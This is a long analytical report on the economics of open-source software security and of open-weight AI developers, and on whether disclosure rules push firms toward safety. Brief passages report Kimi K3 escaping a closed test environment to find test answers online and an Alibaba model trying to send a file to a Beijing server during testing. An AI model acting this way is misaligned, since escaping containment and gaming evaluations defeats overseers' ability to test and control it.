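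cost of replacing everything once = sum of (cost of each package)

cost if every firm writes its own = sum of (cost of each package × number of firms using it)

Writing the public code once would cost an estimated $4.15 billion, while having every firm that uses it write its own version would cost $8.8 trillion. The ratio implies that each dollar's worth of this code was in use at about 2,100 firms on average. Companies around the world spent roughly $3.4 trillion on software in 2020, so adding $8.8 trillion would multiply their spending by about 3.5.

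The larger figure exaggerates what companies would lose without open source. If Apache disappeared, 2,100 firms would not each write a web server. Most would buy one from a company that had written it once, and some would do without. openpath.quest's *Questioning the Value of Open Source Software* notes that the Linux Foundation paid for the research. The estimate does show how much duplication shared code can prevent. But it measures the value of existing code, so it provides little evidence about how fast software improves.

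Evidence on start-ups is more relevant to how fast capabilities advance. Rich countries have more programmers and more new companies, so a simple comparison of countries would overstate the benefit of open source. To address this, *Open Source Software and Global Entrepreneurship*, by Wright, Nagle and Greenstein, uses instrumental variables, which are factors that affect how much a country's programmers contribute to open source but should affect start-ups only through those contributions. The paper measures contributions on GitHub, the largest website for sharing code.

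When contributions from a country rose by 1%, the number of new IT companies there rose by 0.2–0.4%, according to the Open Logistics Foundation's summary of the 2021 version. Wright and colleagues also reported that the number of financing deals rose by 0.6% and their value by 0.97%. The gains were larger in countries with higher incomes and better-educated people. The method works only if the instruments affect start-ups solely through contributions, which nobody can fully test.

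The same pattern appears among established companies. *Open Source Software and Firm Productivity* (Nagle, 2019) found that using free software raised productivity at firms that already had complementary capabilities, but found no such effect at firms without them.

### OpenSSL before Heartbleed

Red Hat's history supports the idea that sharing code moves competition towards reliability, but the history of OpenSSL, which many websites use to encrypt their traffic, fits it less well. In April 2014, researchers revealed a flaw called Heartbleed that let anyone read pieces of a server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. The flaw had been in released versions for two years.

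Many large companies relied on OpenSSL, but it received about $2,000 a year in donations (SDxCentral, 2014). ACM Queue calculated that this would pay a good programmer for about 20 hours to maintain more than half a million lines of code. The project had one full-time employee, but Steve Marquess, who ran its finances, said it needed about six (ITPro, *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed*). In the week after the Heartbleed flaw became public, donations reached about $9,000, mostly from individuals.

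The $2,000 doesn't include what OpenSSL's developers earned from consulting. Much of that work was helping customers pass the tests for FIPS, a US government standard for encryption software. A company that wants to sell to federal agencies needs a certificate and will pay for one. Paying somebody to reread old code gives it no comparable advantage, because its competitors use the same code and become safer too.

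Suppose 1,000 companies would each gain $5,000 a year from a safer OpenSSL, and six engineers cost $1.2 million. Together the companies would gain $5 million, so the engineers are worth hiring. But a company that hired them alone would pay $1.2 million to gain $5,000. If all 1,000 split the cost, each would pay $1,200. But any one company could still save its $1,200 by leaving the other 999 to pay, and the project would lose only 0.1% of its funding.

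A very large company might gain enough to pay for everything itself, but it would still prefer that another large company pay. Lerner and Tirole expected this in 2000, when they wrote that companies' subsidies for open source would stay limited unless the beneficiaries formed a consortium.

Programmers have little personal reason to check existing code for mistakes. The chance to build a reputation draws them to new projects with interesting unsolved problems. Rereading someone else's encryption code is slow, and a reader who finds no mistakes has nothing to show an employer.

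Red Hat's subscribers were also exposed to Heartbleed, because the company had shipped the flawed version of OpenSSL. Red Hat delivered a fix within about a day. Customers got the fast repair they had paid for, but their subscriptions had not funded enough scrutiny of OpenSSL to catch the flaw earlier.

### The XZ backdoor

Ten years later, an attacker exploited a similar weakness in XZ, a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. A single volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years without pay. From 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent him useful improvements, while other accounts complained that he was working too slowly and pressed him to accept help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a hidden backdoor. The backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on many of the machines that installed that version.

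Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor by accident a month later because logins on his test machine were taking half a second longer than they should. It had reached only test versions and a few fast-moving releases of Linux. Red Hat's paid product used an older version of the compromised code, so this time its customers' preference for old, tested software protected them.

Lack of money only partly explains the XZ case, since a patient attacker might have fooled a paid maintainer too. But Collin was short of help, which made an unknown volunteer hard to refuse. With a salary and a trusted colleague, he could have taken longer to decide whom to trust. Nobody had been paid to look for the problem, but once Freund noticed it, the public code let him trace it.

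### Who pays for shared code now

Two weeks after Heartbleed, 13 companies joined the Linux Foundation's Core Infrastructure Initiative, the kind of consortium Lerner and Tirole had in mind. Within a year the initiative was paying two of OpenSSL's main developers, and it arranged the team's first meeting in 15 years, according to the Linux Foundation's *Answering the Call for Werner Kochs Everywhere*. The same post warned that only a couple of people maintained the software that synchronizes the world's computer clocks. A fund can help only the projects it knows about, and few people outside Linux development had heard of XZ before 2024.

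OpenSSL moved towards Red Hat's model. By 2023 it had a commercial arm that sold support to companies and whose consultants also developed the shared code (OpenSSL, 2023). This works for a famous project whose users want support, but a small compression library has much less to sell.

Later funds are larger but still modest. The Linux Foundation has announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security, which is 0.3% of Hoffmann and colleagues' estimate of the cost of writing the most widely used packages once. Since May 2026, another fund, Alpha-Omega, has paid for engineers to work inside communities such as those around Rust, PHP and the Linux kernel. According to its programme page, *SEIRs*, most such communities have no dedicated staff to handle the growing number of security reports.

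The European Union has tried to change companies' incentives with the Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024. The Act makes companies that sell software or connected devices responsible for the open-source components inside them. A company that finds a flaw in a component must tell the people who maintain it and share any fix it writes. Volunteers who do not sell anything are exempt. Duties to report actively exploited flaws began in September 2026, and most of the others begin in December 2027. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, so waiting for somebody else to fix a shared component should become more expensive. The Act does not make companies pay maintainers, and it is too early to tell whether companies will choose to.

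### When AI finds the flaws

AI has made it much easier to look for flaws, work that nobody wanted to fund. At first this mostly wasted maintainers' time. In January 2026, the developer of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws because so many AI-written reports were poor. That spring, stronger models began producing large numbers of reports about real flaws, according to *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026). Reports and enquiries to OpenSSL's security team rose from about nine a month to about 70. If each takes two hours to check, that is 140 hours a month, or most of one engineer's time.

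Many security reports are duplicates. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May 2026 that the kernel's security mailing list had become nearly unmanageable because researchers were using the same AI tools and finding the same flaws. Reports on that list are private, so researchers cannot see whether someone else has already reported a flaw.

Fixing flaws has not kept up with finding them. SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026) reports that Athena, a coalition of about two dozen companies, had processed more than 20,000 findings and written more than 2,000 patches by June 2026. The gap may be smaller than these figures suggest, because some findings are mistaken and others describe the same flaw. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft in which checking reduced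 thousands of raw findings to 99 reports for six projects. That checking costs money, and *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that many projects still lack reliable funding for upkeep.

The largest new commitment is a commercial one from IBM and Red Hat, which IBM bought in 2019. In May 2026 they pledged $5 billion for open-source security. In July IBM launched Lightwell, a service with more than 6,500 repaired packages (IBM, 2026), and by October it had fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java libraries. The companies send applicable fixes back to the original projects, so people who pay nothing also benefit. Paying customers get fixes adapted to the old versions they still run. Top-tier customers, at first only financial firms, can also request repairs while a flaw is still secret.

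IBM charges for repairing shared code by selling some users faster, more convenient access to repairs that everyone gets later. This can fund a lot of work on libraries that banks use, but IBM has less reason to examine a component that no paying customer has asked about. The volunteers who receive its fixes also still have to review them.

By late 2026, companies were spending far more on shared code than before Heartbleed, but mostly on reliability they could sell to a particular customer, such as support, certification, fixes for old versions and early warning. There was still too little money for work that helps every user equally, such as reviewing old code, adding a second maintainer to projects that have only one and sorting incoming reports.

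The same division could arise with published AI methods. A company would have good reason to test its own model, because customers can choose a more reliable one. It would have less reason to look for hidden faults in a training recipe that everybody uses, since a fix would improve its competitors' models as much as its own.

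## What do AI developers who publish their models and methods compete on?

Several AI developers publish the weights of their models, and some also describe how they built them. Their behavior is the closest thing to a natural experiment on how AI companies compete when rivals can copy them. So far they have competed mainly on price, efficiency, speed of release and the services around their models. Safety was hardly a selling point until late 2026. Two of the largest of these developers have stopped publishing the weights of their best models.

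### What they publish and how they earn money

| Developer | What it publishes | What it keeps back | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Weights, technical reports, some code | Training data | Investors, and customers who pay it to run its models |
| Moonshot | Weights, a report on Kimi K3, some code | Training data | Investors, and customers of its apps and hosting |
| Alibaba | Weights of its smaller models and of one flagship | Weights of its other flagships, training data | Online shopping and cloud computing |
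| Meta | Llama weights and papers, until 2025 | Weights of its 2026 flagship | Advertising |
| Ai2 | Weights, data, code and reports | Very little | Donations and grants |

DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash in September 2026 with a technical report and a licence that allows anyone to use the model commercially. The Information's *DeepSeek's Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* puts the company's revenue at $70.7 million for the first seven months of 2026. By September DeepSeek was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, helped by a price rise, according to The Information's *DeepSeek's Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*. A company can therefore raise its prices even when customers could download the same model for free, perhaps because few of them have the chips to run it.

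Most of DeepSeek's money still comes from investors. It completed a $15 billion funding round in October (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO*, 2026), about 200 times its revenue for those seven months. The Chinese internet company Tencent was the largest outside investor in its first round, putting in about 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion), according to 刘's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续* (2026). Tencent also uses V4.1-Flash in its own office and coding apps, so it gains when the model improves even if other companies have it too, as Cornish mine owners gained from better engines that other mines also used.

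Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, along with a technical report and some of the code it uses to run large models, The Decoder reports. The weights came with a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Moonshot's launch post for the next version, K3.1 Pro, was mostly a list of test scores (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). So a developer can keep releasing weights while revealing less about its methods.

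Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it can charge customers for running a model whose weights are free. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Hugging Face figures showing that developers had published more than 150,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models by August 2026. But other cloud companies can host Qwen too, so Alibaba gets only part of the business it creates.

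Ai2 is the most open of the five. As a nonprofit, it does not need to sell access to its Olmo models. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chip maker Nvidia together promised it $152 million for open models. Nvidia sells more chips when more people train models, so its share is partly an investment in demand for its chips. Ai2 competes mainly for grants, researchers and influence, as a university laboratory does.

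### Price, efficiency and speed

Companies charge for running a model by the token, which is a word or part of a word. At off-peak times, DeepSeek charges $0.15 per million tokens that V4.1-Flash reads and $0.60 per million that it writes, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* (Franzen, 2026). Text that the model has recently read costs $0.003 per million tokens. Prices double at peak times.

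The discount for repeated text matters most to customers who run AI agents, because an agent rereads the same instructions and files at every step. If an agent reads 10 million tokens during a task, 9 million of them repeated, and writes 100,000, the task costs about $0.24 with the discount and $1.56 without it.

DeepSeek achieved these prices partly through better methods. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion weights but uses only 8 billion of them for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. DeepSeek reports that the model also stores data about earlier text in a quarter of the fast memory that the previous generation needed. The company published a paper about the design, so competitors can try to copy it.

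Alibaba cut its prices two months later. Its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, costs $1.50 per million tokens read and $4.50 per million written, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026). On Alibaba's internal test of office work, the average cost of a task fell from $4.43 to $1.67. The price for new text fell by 25% and the price for repeated text by 70%, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for AI programmers. DeepSeek had also cut its price for repeated text by 60%, one of its largest cuts. Both companies seem to be competing for customers who run agents.

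Moonshot, an open-weight developer, put more emphasis on ability than on low prices. The Decoder found that its Kimi K3 model cost only slightly less than the leading closed models. Moonshot reported that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

All three Chinese companies release new models quickly. DeepSeek replaced V4.1-Flash with a clearly better version after 37 days. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro 99 days after K3, and Alibaba released Qwen4-Max 106 days after its previous flagship. Closed developers also release models often, so publication may not be the reason for this pace, although quick releases make sense for a company whose competitors can start running its latest model within hours.

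Free weights also let other companies compete to run the same model. OpenRouter is a marketplace where programmers can buy access to models from many hosts. The input price there for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash changed five times between 9 and 17 November 2026, ranging from $0.006 to $0.15 per million tokens, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek cuts output prices for V4 Flash models* (2026). That page attributes the changes to DeepSeek, but DeepSeek's own off-peak price is $0.15, so the lower prices may have come from other hosts.

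To keep customers, the developers offer products and services that other hosts cannot easily match. DeepSeek makes its own agent software, Harness, and trained V4.1-Flash to work with it. 刘 reports that the head of the Harness team advertised about 150 engineering jobs two days before the model's release. DeepSeek also invites customers with 2,000 or more AI chips to discuss running the model themselves. Alibaba sells Qwen through office and coding apps as well as its cloud.

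### Is safety part of the competition?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, regularly asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies on safety. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and evidence up to 3 June 2026. Three closed developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, ranked highest, but none scored above a C+. DeepSeek failed. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, which makes the open-weight GLM models, had not published safety frameworks, which are plans for assessing and limiting serious risks. The panel did not grade Moonshot or Ai2.

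Factors other than openness could also explain these grades. The American company xAI failed too, though it mostly sells closed models. The top three companies are much richer than DeepSeek and can afford larger safety teams. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the grades cover governance and transparency as well as testing, so they do not certify how safely any particular model behaves.

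The index shows that whether a company publishes its weights or methods is a poor guide to how much it reveals about safety. Anthropic keeps its weights and most of its training methods private, but the panel praised it for leading the industry in transparency. It publishes the rules its models should follow and the standing instructions it gives them. DeepSeek publishes far more that competitors can use but tells the public less about how it handles risks.

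British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, before Moonshot released the weights. The Decoder reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to attack software, although it was much less capable than the best American models. In August, it escaped from a closed test environment to look up a test's answers online.

Before training K3.1 Pro for release, Moonshot removed material related to hacking from the model's training text and reinforcement learning tasks. It also trained a similar version without these cuts to measure the difference. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the share of real software flaws that each model exploited in Moonshot's own test.

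| Model | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The released model is still more than twice as successful as K3, so the cuts only slowed the growth of a dangerous ability. But without them, Moonshot would have given away a better hacking model than the one DeepSeek had already released. The cuts fit Moonshot's stated aim, quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), of not extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights. Moonshot probably lost few customers over the cuts, because it kept the model's general coding skills.

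Government pressure may also have influenced Moonshot. A week before the announcement, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting tools that find software flaws. Moonshot had already trained two versions, so it must have begun filtering its data before the proposal, but it could have expected it.

Alibaba announced a similar step with Qwen4-Max in November, removing data meant to improve attack skills and keeping data for finding and repairing flaws. This followed a complaint from the Canadian developer Cohere that one of Alibaba's open-weight models had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test. Cohere could embarrass Alibaba in front of business customers by publicising the fault, which gave Alibaba a commercial reason to talk about safety.

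DeepSeek had taken a different approach in September, when its launch charts for V4.1-Flash included CyberGym, a cybersecurity test on which the model beat every other model shown, according to 刘. A month later, another developer deliberately reduced roughly the same ability that DeepSeek had advertised. Two companies' decisions within four weeks are too few to show that open developers now compete on safety, but they show that a company can limit a dangerous skill while still competing on coding.

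Closed developers have also weakened their safety promises because of competition. The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models approached certain levels of danger, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors did.

### Alibaba and Meta close their best models

If companies publish only while they are behind, voluntary openness will end as soon as one of them takes the lead. The two most important withdrawals do not quite follow this pattern, because neither company was clearly ahead when it closed its best model.

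Alibaba kept the weights of its largest models private from late 2025, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. It made an exception in August 2026, when it released the weights of a text-only version of Qwen3.8-Max. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* recounts that this came a few weeks after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, then the most capable open-weight model. In November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights and promised to release weights only for smaller models in the series.

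Alibaba published results for Qwen4-Max on 16 tests. The model came first on four, and Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 led on the other twelve. Alibaba described the main changes to the model's design but withheld the model itself. It may simply have returned to its usual practice once it no longer needed to respond to Moonshot.

Meta made Llama's weights widely available until 2025. In a July 2024 letter, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that giving models away would not hurt Meta's revenue because the company did not earn its money by selling access to them. *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (Lambert, 2026) calls the letter one of the clearest accounts of the strategy. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark through its own apps and a paid service for programmers, without releasing the weights. Once a company sells access to its model,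 free weights compete with its own product. That spring Meta trailed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which had the three best models on Epoch AI's index.

Meta also rose from sixth to fourth place in the Safety Index between December 2025 and July 2026. The panel credited a more detailed safety framework and rewards for people who report catastrophic risks. Neither requires closed weights, so the rise is not evidence that closing a model makes a company safer.

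OpenAI moved slightly in the other direction in August 2025, when it released the weights of two smaller models, called gpt-oss, but kept its best models private. These cases suggest that companies publish what they do not expect to sell, or what they need to publish to get noticed. The best model is easier to sell, but a company with a large cloud business or billions of users may be able to sell one that is only close to the best.

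### How much should a leader reveal?

Xu and colleagues work out when a leading developer would choose openness if it also helps a future competitor. In their model, a customer, such as a coding software company, adapts the leader's AI model for its own product. Later a competitor offers another AI model at a low price, and the customer decides whether to switch.

Openness here means anything that makes a model easier to adapt, such as weights, documentation and tools. In the first period, the customer's cost is

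cost of adapting = c · Q² / (1 + η)

Here Q is the quality of the customer's product, c sets how expensive quality is, and η is the leader's openness. Users use a better product more, so Q also measures how much they use it. In the second period, two things reduce the customer's costs. If it stays with the leader, its experience with that model divides the cost by 1 + kQ, where k is how much it learns from each unit of use. If it switches, it can reuse what the leader made public, which divides the cost by 1 + η. By then both developers are fully open and charge the same low fee, so the customer stays if

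k · Q ≥ η

A leader that reveals more therefore needs a customer with more experience of its model. It can get one by charging a lower initial fee, which encourages the customer to build a better product. The table uses numbers from one of the paper's illustrations, in which the customer earns 5 per unit of use, c is 1, the leader can charge 2.5 or 0.5, and openness can go up to 1.5. The last two columns show the total benefits to both developers, the customer and the users over the two periods.

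| Learning, k | Leader's best strategy | First fee | Openness | Total benefit | Total benefit if the law requires full openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Reveal everything, charge a high fee and lose the customer later | 2.5 | 1.50 | 154 | 154 |
| 0.20 | Reveal little, charge a high fee and keep the customer | 2.5 | 0.33 | 56 | 154 |
| 0.26 | Reveal a lot, charge a low fee and keep the customer | 0.5 | 1.41 | 159 | 154 |

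The leader's openness first falls and then rises as customers learn more from using a model. When customers learn little, keeping them would cost the leader too much, so it opens everything and earns what it can at the start. When they learn more, keeping them is worthwhile only if the leader hides enough to make switching hard. When they learn a great deal, their experience is enough to keep them with the leader, so it can be more open again.

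A law requiring full openness also changes the fee the leader charges. In the last row, the leader can no longer keep the customer, so it has no reason to start with a low fee and raises the starting fee from 0.5 to 2.5. The customer then builds a worse product in the first period, and the total benefit falls by about 3%, which Xu and colleagues call an "openness trap". In the middle row, the same law almost triples the total benefit.

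With these numbers, the trap appears only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, at the top of the range the economic model covers. It can also disappear if customers can use their experience with one AI model to adapt another. Software that lets customers swap AI models would make this more likely. The economic model is therefore better evidence that a disclosure law will lead developers to change their prices than that it will usually do harm.

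The model also fits recent events only loosely. DeepSeek's low prices and free weights resemble the strategy in the last row, but a company trying to attract investors might do the same. Alibaba cut its prices while withholding its weights. In the model, a leader that keeps its customer by revealing little also charges a high initial fee. The difference may be because Qwen4-Max was cheaper to run than its predecessor.

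Xu and colleagues deliberately leave out research and assume that the two AI models are about equally capable, so their result cannot show whether a publication rule would speed up progress. The result also applies more directly to weights and tools than to training methods. Publishing all research would still leave weights private, so it might help competitors improve their models without making it much easier for customers to switch.

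### Other reasons these companies behave as they do

DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models have been months behind the best closed models, so the two companies have less to lose by publishing. A company that is behind would have to offer lower prices or some other advantage even if it published nothing, so their low prices may come more from being behind than from being open.

American export rules also limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, and in July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. A company with few chips has a strong reason to make its models efficient, whether or not it publishes them. It also loses less business by letting others host its model, because it could not serve every customer itself. DeepSeek charges twice as much at busy times to balance demand, which suggests that its capacity is limited.

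These companies also chose what to publish and could stop, as Alibaba and Meta did. A law requiring every company to publish its methods would remove that choice and change what each company gets from openness. DeepSeek attracts attention from programmers, investors and recruits partly because the leading American companies keep their best models closed. If those companies had to publish their methods too, DeepSeek would stand out less, but it could read OpenAI's research as easily as OpenAI now reads DeepSeek's.

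## When does disclosure push firms towards safety and reliability?

Open-weight developers have so far competed mostly on price, efficiency and service. Some hope a publication rule would make safety matter more, because if no company could profit from a secret training method, companies would compete to be the most trustworthy.

Disclosure would push firms towards safety only if spending on safety were more profitable than the other spending still open to them. Buyers, insurers or courts would have to reward it, and competitors would have to be unable to copy it immediately. Many safety techniques are themselves training methods, so a rule requiring firms to publish their methods would also reduce the reward for inventing them.

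### Where the next dollar goes

Suppose an AI company has one more dollar to spend. It could look for a method that makes its models more capable, or for one that makes them safer. It could buy computing power. It could also spend the dollar on careful operations, such as testing each release, watching for misuse and fixing faults quickly. A new method earns extra money only while competitors lack it, so

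return on a method = return from a full year's lead × months of lead / 12

The returns in this table are an illustration, not estimates.

| What the dollar buys | Methods stay secret for a year | Rivals copy methods after three months | Rivals copy after three months, and operations pay twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability method | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Safety method | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
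| Computing power | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Careful operations | 1.20 | 1.20 | 2.40 |

If the company can keep a method secret for a year, it spends the dollar on finding a capability method. If publication cuts that lead to three months, capability and safety methods both lose three-quarters of their value, and the company buys chips instead. Finding a safety method drops from the second-best use of the dollar to the worst.

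Liability for accidents could double the return on operations by making each accident more expensive, and published safety scores could double it by attracting customers. The company would then spend the dollar on operations, but only because publication has also made the capability method less profitable. If methods stayed secret for a year, the capability method would still return more, 3 compared with 2.4. In this example, a company that can keep its methods secret for more than 9.6 months will choose the capability method even when operations pay double.

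Real companies split their budgets because each kind of spending brings smaller returns as they do more of it. Publishing methods could also raise the return on computing power, since a better training recipe gets more out of each chip. Companies would then need an even larger reward from operations to spend money there instead.

Liability can also reward safety methods, because a company that pays for its own accidents saves money when a new method prevents them. It keeps that saving even if every competitor copies the method. If the saving came to 1.5 per dollar, the safety method would return 2.0 with a three-month lead instead of 0.5, which is more than chips would return. Copying more easily removes the reward from customers, who have little reason to pay one company extra for safety that every company offers.

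### Risks that customers notice

Companies already have commercial reasons to prevent common failures. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of hallucinations, in which a model presents invented claims as fact. Hallucinations put off customers such as banks, so a company that eliminated them would gain a large advantage. Preventing a rare catastrophe brings no such advantage, because customers can't easily tell whether a company has cut the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. A start-up that must show investors fast growth also may not survive long enough to benefit.

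Trout cites reports of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities and OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on the control of superhuman AI as evidence that companies neglect catastrophic risks. In a survey of machine learning experts, 70% also wanted more emphasis on safety research. This is suggestive, but such a survey cannot show how much safety research would be enough.

Courts can make a company pay for harm only up to what it owns. If a company has $5 billion and faces a 1% chance of causing $20 billion in damage, its expected loss is $50 million, while the expected harm is $200 million. Trout thinks the largest technology companies could pay a $20 billion claim but several start-ups might not be able to. However, Trout considers the race for market share at least as large a problem, and doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would behave very differently if their companies had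 to keep $20 billion in cash.

Compulsory insurance could help if insurers inspected AI companies and refused to cover careless ones. It could also make companies less careful, because the insurer would pay for their accidents, and insurers in other industries have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers. Trout therefore recommends a narrow requirement for catastrophic risks, preferably with a single specialised insurer owned by the companies it covers. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.

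### Grades in restaurant windows

The best-known evidence that published safety results can change firms' behaviour comes from restaurants. In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. Within a month, the county voted to make restaurants display their hygiene inspection results as a letter grade in the window, starting in January 1998. Individual cities could adopt the rule later or not at all.

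Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied hygiene grade cards by matching inspection scores for 13,544 restaurants with their sales-tax records. Before the cards were introduced, a restaurant's hygiene score had no effect on its revenue. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B. The cards also raised inspection scores by about 5%. The effects were nearly as large in cities where displaying the card was voluntary, perhaps because restaurants expected it to become compulsory.

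Scores could also have risen because inspectors became more lenient, so Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions. The idea was to compare food-related illness with other digestive illness, both in Los Angeles and in the rest of California:

effect of grades = (change in food-related illness in Los Angeles − change elsewhere) − (change in other digestive illness in Los Angeles − change elsewhere)

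Researchers found that restaurant grades cut hospital admissions for food-related illness by 20%. Nearly 30 places around the world later adopted such grades, and supporters often cited this figure.

The figure has not held up well. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) collected hospital data from 1983 to 2009, whereas the original study used five years of data. California's largest salmonella outbreak had hit the south of the state before the grades began, and admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since 1994. When they applied the original method to other Southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading, they found nearly the same apparent effect. The effect in Los Angeles disappeared when they compared it with the rest of Southern California and let the two kinds of illness follow separate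 trends.

In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) confirmed that foodborne illness in Los Angeles had fallen relative to central and northern California, but not significantly relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) questioned this explanation because it would require one county's rule to have cut illness by about 20% across all of Southern California almost at once.

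Nobody in this exchange challenged the findings on scores and revenue. But without the hospital result, it is hard to tell how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens rather than more lenient inspectors.

Later evidence from New York City provides some support. *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (Food Safety News, 2018) reports that Salmonella infections in the city fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state in the first five years of restaurant grades, compared with the five years before. This comparison has a similar weakness, because other changes in the city at the time could have contributed.

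While planning an experiment with restaurant grades in Seattle, Ho and colleagues found in the Los Angeles data that hospital admissions for food poisoning varied so much by chance that even a 20% fall would be hard to detect. AI catastrophes should be far rarer than food poisoning, so a regulator could not judge a safety score by counting them. It would have to rely on tests and smaller accidents.

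A restaurant grade is also unusually easy to use, since customers see a single letter as they decide where to eat. Other disclosures have had weaker effects. Ho and colleagues cite a study in which report cards had only a minimal effect on getting patients to choose better nursing homes. Shen and colleagues warn that AI companies may similarly disclose information about their data without changing what they do. A technical summary on a company's website is less likely to affect its sales than a score that large customers check before they sign a contract.

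### Surgeons and the sickest patients

A published score can also lead firms to improve the score without improving safety. New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery in December 1990 and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons know things about their patients that aren't in the records.

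Suppose a hospital operates on 80 moderately ill patients, of whom 2% die, and 20 very ill ones, of whom 10% die. Its death rate is 3.6%. If it turns away 10 of the very ill patients, the rate drops to 2.9%, although its surgeons are no better. If those 10 each have a 20% chance of dying without surgery, total expected deaths rise from 3.6 to 4.6. Adjusting the death rate for how ill patients are would remove the hospital's reason to turn them away only if the adjustment were perfect.

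Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this behaviour by comparing changes among elderly patients in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states from 1987 to 1994. Hospitals can usually choose which patients get a bypass, but they have to admit people with heart attacks. If bypass patients became healthier and heart attack patients did not, hospitals had probably been choosing healthier patients for bypasses.

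Bypass patients in the two states became 3.7–5.3% less ill relative to those elsewhere, judging by how much hospital care they had needed the year before. Heart attack patients did not become healthier. Surgeons performed more bypasses overall, but all the extra operations went to healthier patients. In an earlier survey, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards led them to accept only healthier candidates.

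Sicker patients did worse, while healthier patients gained slightly. Among people with heart attacks who had also been in hospital the year before, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. One benefit of the report cards was that more of the seriously ill went to teaching hospitals, which Dranove and colleagues used as a rough sign of quality. They still concluded that the cards had harmed patients overall, at least in the short run. Earlier studies in New York had found large improvements in care, but they included only people who had the operation, not those surgeons had turned away.

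A discussion paper, *Do health care report cards cause providers to select patients*, disputes part of this. It studies a period in the early 1990s when Pennsylvania's hospitals already had a reason to choose healthier patients, but patients could not yet see the report cards. Deaths among bypass patients fell by only 0.05 percentage points. Better surgery and healthier patients should each have reduced deaths, so there was probably little of either during that period. Hospitals may still have become choosier once the public could see the results.

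An AI company could raise its safety score by tuning its models to the published tests, as some open-weight developers seem to do with capability tests. It could also keep its model away from difficult uses, such as medical advice. This might deprive patients of useful help, or it might be sensible caution if the model is unreliable. The company would score better either way if the score simply counted accidents, so the score would have to account for the difficulty and risk of a model's work.

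### Making software flaws public

Publishing a specific fault puts more direct pressure on the firm that can fix it. Software companies and security researchers have long argued about this practice, because it warns customers but also helps attackers. Much depends on how quickly companies release fixes, which *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) calls a key part of making software more secure.

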